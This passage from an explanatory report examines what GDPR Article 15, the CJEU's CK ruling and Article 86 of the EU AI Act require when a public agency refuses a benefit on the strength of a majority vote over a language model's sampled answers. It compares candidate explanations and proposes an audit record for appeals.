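Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading ruling on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (paragraph 66, as quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz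 notizen). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment*, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

Under the judgment, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret must give it to an authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports.

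Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives the affected person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, here the agency, of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

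The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. The new date for those in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) stresses that the general date has not changed.

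Going by the wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. An agency could argue that the right has no effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. No court appears to have ruled on this. Complying now is safer, since the GDPR duties already apply.

### Which explanation would be enough?

There also appears to be no ruling on a voted answer from a language model, so the following table of each of the four candidate explanations is inferred from the texts.

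| Explanation | Logic involved (GDPR) | System's role (AI Act) | Main elements of the decision (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote count, with the voting rule | Partly: gives the procedure, but not how the claimant's data mattered | Yes, if it also states what the official did | No |
| One sample's reasoning | Partly, and misleading if other winning samples disagree | No | Only if the winning samples share its ground |
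| Merged reasons | Only if they helped to select the answer | No | Partly, if every main ground appears with its count |
| Answer distribution, with tests on changed files | Yes for the facts tested, if the agency also gives the rule | Partly | Partly: shows which facts matter, but not what the samples found |

None of the four meets every duty on its own. The count and the file tests are the best pair, because the count covers the procedure and the tests come close to the court's suggestion about changed data. In the earlier calculation, proof of a low income cut the chance of refusal from about 86% to 14%, and so did proof of residence. A letter that gives the count, both grounds and the effect of each proof would let the claimant understand the refusal and contest it.

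The samples' texts are riskier. The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, and a summary written after the vote is not faithful. Sending all nine samples would avoid that problem but would probably not be concise enough. Premise-based voting would make the duty easier to meet, because the program actually applies the eligibility rule to the majority findings.

These duties concern what the claimant can learn. National administrative law may separately require a refusal to have a valid legal ground, and accurately describing two conflicting grounds might not meet that requirement.

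### A record that a reviewer could check

A letter has to be short, so the agency also needs a full record for an appeal body or a court. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that when many agents share a decision and none may be fully responsible, the ability to trace that decision becomes a key requirement for allowing consequential actions. List cites Winfield and Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", a recorder like an aircraft's that lets investigators reconstruct what a robot did. A voted answer needs only a simpler recorder, because most of the evidence is text.

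| Entry | Benefits case | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Exact instructions and every document in the file | Look for errors or hints, such as a caseworker's note |
| Model version | Exact version, with the date and time of each run | Draw new samples from the same model |
| Settings | Temperature, nine samples, limits on length, random state if available | Check that they match the published policy |
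| All samples | Nine full texts in order, plus any failed or discarded runs | Check the extracted answers and findings |
| Tally | No 6, Yes 3; resident 6–3; income low enough 6–3 | Recount, and spot the conflict |
| Voting rule | Most common final answer | See whether another reasonable rule changes the result |
| Tie-break | Send ties to an official; not needed here | Confirm that nobody chose it after seeing the votes |
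| Dissenting reasons | Samples 1 to 3 found both conditions met | Compare their reading of the documents with the others' |
| People | Who set the rule, approved its use and signed | Know who has to answer |

An agency can change the odds of a decision by discarding runs. Suppose the model answers No to a file 55% of the time, so that a nine-sample vote leads to a refusal in about 62% of runs. If the agency quietly draws nine more samples whenever the first vote is Yes, and keeps the second result, the chance of a refusal rises to about 86%. Each set of nine would look normal on its own, so the agency should fix the number of samples in advance and log every run automatically, in a form that staff cannot edit.

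Keeping the record also limits which products the agency can use. The agency can't keep the full samples if the vendor supplies only summaries of the model's reasoning, and nobody can draw new samples once the vendor retires the model. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027. An appeal can easily take longer than six months, so the agency should keep the record until the time for appeals has run out, and limit access to it because it is full of personal data.

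A merged graph could save the reviewer time, as it seemed to for the students who tried one. But it should link to the original texts, because the extracted steps don't always match them.

In the benefits case, the reviewer would see from the tally that each condition had its own 6 to 3 majority, and from the texts that the six No samples split over the lease and the payslips. The reviewer would then read those two documents. If the lease is valid and the income is below the limit, the reviewer can grant the benefit without finding out why the model answered No six times.
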